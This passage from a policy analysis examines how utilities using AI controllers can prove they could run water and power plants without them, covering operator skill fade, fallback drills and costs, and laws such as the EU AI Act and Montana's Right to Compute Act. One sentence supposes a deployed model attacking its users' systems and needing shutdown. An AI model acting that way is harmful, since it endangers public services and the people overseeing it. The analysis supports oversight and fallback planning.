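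In an undated SANS Institute survey of water facilities, a more encouraging 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without central control. The summary of the results gives no minimum duration, which may explain much of the difference. Running a plant by hand for three days is harder than doing it for one shift, because several crews, including the night shift, have to manage it. Ukraine's distribution companies restored power by hand within hours in 2015 but were still working under constraints two months later.

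Most plants have only a few people who could take over. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key individuals would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. An AI could make this worse if the operator stops replacing experienced staff who retire.

### How skills fade

Some of the best evidence on what people forget when automation does their work comes from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

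Evidence on AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after, a relative drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for part of the drop.

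Neither study involved a utility. If plant operators resemble the pilots, they will remember how to open a valve but may struggle to choose a coagulant dose when the river turns muddy, or to notice that a gauge is wrong. Drills should therefore test decisions as well as physical tasks. The Polish results suggest that skills can fade within months, so a drill held only before the AI is installed would soon be out of date.

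### Proving the fallback before the AI takes over

Under one proposal, an AI could run a plant only after the staff had shown that they could run it without the AI for, say, 72 hours and keep it within its safety and quality limits. The operator would define in advance what triggers a handover to the staff, such as failed sensors, oscillating commands or a suspected intrusion. The person at the control desk could then disconnect the AI without asking its supplier or a separate AI team.

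The operator would also set a target time for staff to stabilise the plant, perhaps 30 minutes, and measure how long they take. This matters because, along with the AI's commands, staff may lose the screen that summarised the plant's condition and the software that sorted urgent alarms from trivial ones. After a withdrawal or a fault, the AI would return first as an adviser and regain control only after staff had compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

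The demonstration would answer a question that 40% of the SANS respondents could not. In the survey report, Jason Christopher wrote, "An untested assumption is not a capability." But running for 72 hours would not prove that a plant could run for the months that CI Fortify plans for. Fatigue, sickness and a shortage of trained people would become bigger problems after the first week.

Keeping enough people would also be expensive. Suppose an AI allows a plant to run with four people on duty, but manual operation needs eight. Covering the four extra posts around the clock takes

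4 × 168 = 672 hours a week,

or about 17 people working 40 hours each. If each costs $100,000 a year, the plant pays about $1.7 million a year for people it rarely needs, which could easily exceed what the AI saves.

Drills cost much less. If each of the plant's five crews practises for 12 hours twice a year with four extra people, those people work 480 extra hours a year, which costs $24,000 at $50 an hour. Drills preserve skills but do not supply the 17 people needed if the AI is withdrawn for months. The plant could keep a list of retired operators and pay them to attend the drills. It could also arrange to borrow staff from other utilities that do not use the same AI. The CI Fortify guidance warns that infrastructure operators will compete for vendors, contractors and supplies in a crisis, and they would compete for experienced staff as well.

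### Simpler automation or a second AI

Conventional automation can reduce the number of people needed. If it holds the set points, the staff only have to choose them and watch for faults, which four people might manage. It can also run for months, whereas people tire. The older program should stay installed and ready to use. The A320's return to earlier software went smoothly partly because airlines could still get it. Conventional automation still needs maintenance, and its vendor can also disappear, so the operator should own a permanent licence, keep spare parts and have at least two people who can modify the program.

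The Pentagon chose the other route and now uses several models. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. For a utility, a second AI from another supplier could preserve most of the savings if the first were withdrawn. The second AI could calculate set points alongside the first without sending them to the plant, so engineers could compare the two every day and have evidence about the second before they needed it.

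Two different AIs can still be withdrawn together. A ban on Chinese models would remove both if both were Chinese, and sanctions against a utility could make every American or European supplier withdraw. The two AIs might also fail together because they run in the same cloud or were trained on data from the same faulty gauge. The second AI protects mainly against a dispute with one supplier or a flaw in one model.

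| Fallback | How long it can run | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working by hand | Days, or months with enough trained people | Fading skills, fatigue and too few staff |
| Conventional automation on site | Months or longer | Bad sensors, poor maintenance and conditions outside its tested range |
| A second AI from another supplier | As long as its supplier and the law allow | A wider ban, a shared cloud or shared data |

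For a service that can't stop, the best first fallback is conventional automation on site, with staff who practise supervising it and can take over individual devices by hand. A second AI is worth adding where the savings justify its cost. A plant without conventional automation should keep its AI in an advisory role until it has built some, or until its staff have shown they can run the plant for as long as it would take to replace the AI.

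## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws require a utility to prove that it can run its plant without its AI. Four texts come close to requiring this, but only two are law: the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025. The third is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, which nine security agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The fourth is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed.

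The table compares what each text requires when a plant loses its AI. Montana has two rows because its legislators removed most of the relevant duties before passing the bill.

| Text | The AI | The service | Test of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance | Operators should be able to bypass it | Should continue under conventional automation or by hand | Advised only in general terms |
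| EU AI Act | Staff must be able to halt it in a safe state | No explicit duty to continue | None specified |
| Montana bill as introduced | Operator must be able to disable it | Operator must be able to continue without it | Required |
| Montana act as passed | No duty | No duty | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer must be able to shut it down | Developer must consider disruption | None |

### The nine-agency guidance

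CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that AI should "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Operators should have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control. They should also set thresholds for when to stop using the AI, for example when its outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. Emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace it.

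The agencies also recommend limiting how far an AI can control equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can invent plausible but false readings. The draft European rules for medicine factories exclude them from critical steps because developers usually build some randomness into them.

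Some of the advice would help if an AI system were withdrawn. Operators should ask vendors whether a product can work on site without continuous internet access, and should keep control over when to disable its AI features. Staff should learn to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses, and keep the manual skills they would need without it.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no times or test criteria for the fallback. It does give targets for an AI's performance in a fictional example, where a system that predicts generator failures has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A single deadline for switching from the AI to the fallback would make little sense across dams, refineries and traffic lights, but the agencies could have told each operator to calculate its own.

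Without that calculation, an operator could follow the advice and still fail the grace-time test. Water takes about 62 minutes on average to pass through Richmond's smaller chlorine basin. If an operator's threshold triggers after 40 minutes of wrong doses and staff then need 30 minutes to take over, the total is 70 minutes, and badly disinfected water is already on its way to customers. The guidance also accepts conventional automation or manual control as the fallback, although manual control would have been too slow for Richmond's filter valves.

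### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that these include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, because their failure could endanger many lives. Medicine supply is not in this category.

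The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the category narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm or damage, so AI that only improves performance, efficiency or cost does not count. A government must also have designated the organisation using the AI as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same AI could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but outside the category at a small one.

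The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples.

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | A system that predicts pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that can detect problems but not act on them |
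| Electricity | A system that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; forecasts of grid imbalances |

The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but excludes the forecasting system because it sees no direct link to harm. None of the water examples is an AI that runs pumps or sets chemical doses. An AI that schedules pumps to save electricity might count as optimisation, even though it could let a city's tanks run low.

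Recital 55 also describes safety components as systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this means the more a plant depends on its AI controller, the weaker the case for calling that controller a safety component. But the Act's general definition includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, and the Commission counts an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. An AI that doses chlorine should probably qualify, and the final guidelines ought to include one as an example.

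The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the start of duties for high-risk AI in infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald explains, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties, and would have a reason to avoid significant improvements to its design.

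### Whether a stop button is enough

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the AI with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 15, the AI must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", is one way to achieve this.

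If an operator presses the stop button because an AI is setting the wrong chlorine dose, another controller, or a person who knows the right dose, has to take over the feed to keep safe water flowing.

Article 15 does not guarantee that either will be available. It allows backup plans as one option, and a supplier could offer a second copy of the same model in another building as its redundancy. That copy would have the same weakness as NATS's backup.

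Under Article 26 of the Act, an operator that has reason to think a high-risk AI presents a risk must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The directive on critical entities requires those organisations to plan for recovery from incidents, including how to resume their service. Neither law specifies a test in which the operator turns off the AI and runs the plant without it.

Technical standards could close part of this gap. For a waterworks, a standard could define the safe state in Article 14 as conventional automation supplying safe water. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points to existing international documents that could help. One covers how to transfer control away from an AI and verify the transfer, and another covers non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

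Sharma and Pursiainen argue that a simple human override is not enough and that the right kind of oversight depends on the task. They would let an AI balance a grid within milliseconds without human approval if it had fixed limits and a fallback, but would require a person to approve each step in restoring service after a failure. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but the Richmond case supports the distinction, because the filter valves had to close automatically while staff had many hours to decide how to restart the plant.

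### Montana and the bills that followed

The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required organisations using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would have had to consider the disruption to infrastructure before a full shutdown and have a fallback mechanism. They would also have had to review their plans every year and test that they could keep operating without the AI.

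Legislators removed all of this. The version that the Montana Legislature passed only requires the organisation to write a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the AI. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act does not require a way to turn the AI off, a fallback or a test.

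The duty applies only to AI that makes or is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. A utility could argue that changing a pump's speed is not consequential. The act also excludes tools that give recommendations in natural language, if they are subject to a policy against generating unlawful content. A language model that advises operators on chemical doses could therefore be exempt, although the nine agencies consider language models especially unsuitable for safety decisions.

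Some supporters describe the first version of the law as if it had passed. Palmetto Promise Institute's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* lists override mechanisms and annual reviews of fallback procedures among the law's provisions. Legislators in other states should therefore read the enacted text before using the law as a model.

An Ohio House committee has approved the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which would impose a similar duty but allow an operator to write the policy before or soon after deployment. It repeats Montana's reference to an AI standard numbered 4200, presumably a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. The bill would allow the state to restrict computing to protect the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure, but would not require operators to ensure it.

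South Carolina legislators introduced a similar bill in January 2026. New Hampshire's version did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). ALEC, which drafts model bills for states, left the duty out of its *Right to Compute Act*. The model bill mentions a risk policy for infrastructure only as an example of a goal that could justify restrictions. States that copy it would have less protection than Montana.

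A stricter 2026 California bill, SB 1011, covers AI that changes set points, valve positions and pressures at electricity and gas utilities. According to a California Senate analysis, it would require a process for qualified staff to override the AI, and would ban high-risk uses unless a person reviewed and approved the result. E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* reported that the bill would also require testing before use. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

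Human approval would keep staff involved, but it could become a formality. An AI that adjusts a plant every five minutes sends 288 sets of commands a day, and Google's staff found it too much work to apply such recommendations by hand. Staff who reject a command need to know what to do instead, so a utility subject to this rule would still need to practise running without the AI.

### Shutting down a model that a utility uses

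SB 1047 would have applied to developers of very large AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely, including every copy and derivative under the developer's control. When shutting it down, the developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Montana's first draft applied almost the same wording to the organisation using the AI.

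Of the four texts, SB 1047 dealt most directly with suppliers withdrawing service. It would have required developers to consider the disruption this could cause, but that duty would not have kept any service running. A developer may not know that a customer's account controls a chlorine feed. Utilities could tell their suppliers which accounts control vital equipment, so that the suppliers could give those customers notice or disconnect them last.

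A waterworks is one of the worst places to leave a model running if it is attacking its users' systems, but without a fallback, shutting it down would cause a sudden loss of control at the plant. A tested fallback largely removes this conflict, because the developer can then shut down the model at once without cutting off the water.

Members of the US House of Representatives proposed a federal AI shutdown law in 2026. Companies would have to be able to suspend individual accounts or uses as well as shut down a model entirely, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Regulators could match their response to the threat, from slowing a model to stopping it. A utility could keep using the model if the danger came from one group of other users, but every customer would lose access if the model itself were unsafe.

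### The case for binding fallback tests

One argument for making tests compulsory is that the utility keeps an AI's energy savings, while other people bear much of the cost of an outage, as airlines and passengers did after the NATS failure. Voluntary guidance cannot correct that imbalance. A compulsory test would also show operators how long they could run by hand, which many practitioners in the SANS survey did not know.

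Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose that governments and companies build in resilience now, before reversing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene. They compare the spread of AI in infrastructure to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

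A fallback test fits this proposal because failures are cheapest to fix before a plant changes. While the conventional controls are still connected and experienced operators still work there, fixing a failure may take only a repair or more training. It could mean rebuilding much of the control system once the owner has removed the controls and the operators have retired.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and that those services increasingly need AI. If a grid relies on a remote AI to restart after a blackout, the AI's data centre may itself be waiting for power. Richmond's pressure-driven valves caused a smaller version of this problem. A fallback test should therefore include a restart with the AI's data centre and network unavailable. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, separately called for stress tests of the infrastructure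 that AI runs on.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, urges the United States to make the ability to keep operating a central aim of its AI security policy. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

Regulators already set tests or deadlines for other fallbacks. Wisconsin requires challenge tests at unattended water plants, and backup grid control centres have a two-hour limit for taking over. A rule for AI could build on these requirements by making an operator turn off the AI without warning the shift, then keep the plant within its safety limits while supplying a stated minimum. Nobody can run a seven-month test, so the operator would also have to show that it had the staff, licences and spare parts to continue for as long as a replacement would take.

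### Cost and frozen designs

A small utility might spend more on compliance than it saves by using AI, especially if it had to keep extra staff to run the plant by hand for months. A rule that accepted conventional automation as the fallback would avoid much of that expense. Regulators could also let small plants with the same equipment share a test team. If a plant still couldn't afford the tests, it could use the AI only to advise its operators.

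Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, object more broadly to laws that make people ask permission before using computing tools. They cite SB 1047, which set its thresholds by a model's scale and computing power, and warn that such rules could spread from the largest developers to everyone else. They would rather regulate harmful conduct. That is a reasonable default for a business whose mistakes affect few people, but penalties come too late for a city that has already lost its water. Barkley and Chinault also support targeted safeguards for critical infrastructure, including human override mechanisms. A fallback test would require more than an override but apply to the same limited group of users.

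A badly written rule could also delay or prevent improvements. If every change to the AI required a new 72-hour test, a utility with monthly updates would spend 864 hours a year on testing, about a tenth of its operating time. It would probably postpone updates, including security fixes. A rule that required a particular kind of controller or a fixed number of staff could prevent the utility from adopting a better fallback later.

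Regulators can avoid most of this by testing the result and leaving the method to the operator, as the FDA does with makers of automatic insulin algorithms. A fallback test also stays valid for longer than a test of the AI, because retraining the AI doesn't change the conventional controller. However, retraining can change the plant's condition when that controller takes over, for example if the new version keeps less water in the tanks. A two-hour handover test after each monthly update would check this. Together with one full test a year, these tests would take 96 hours, or about 1% of the year.

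A failed test could interrupt the service. Operators can reduce this risk by starting with full tanks or spare generating capacity and agreeing in advance when to stop. Regulators should not punish a utility for a failure that it finds in a test and reports, or managers will choose easy test conditions. But regulators should restrict the AI to an advisory role until the utility fixes the fallback and passes the test.
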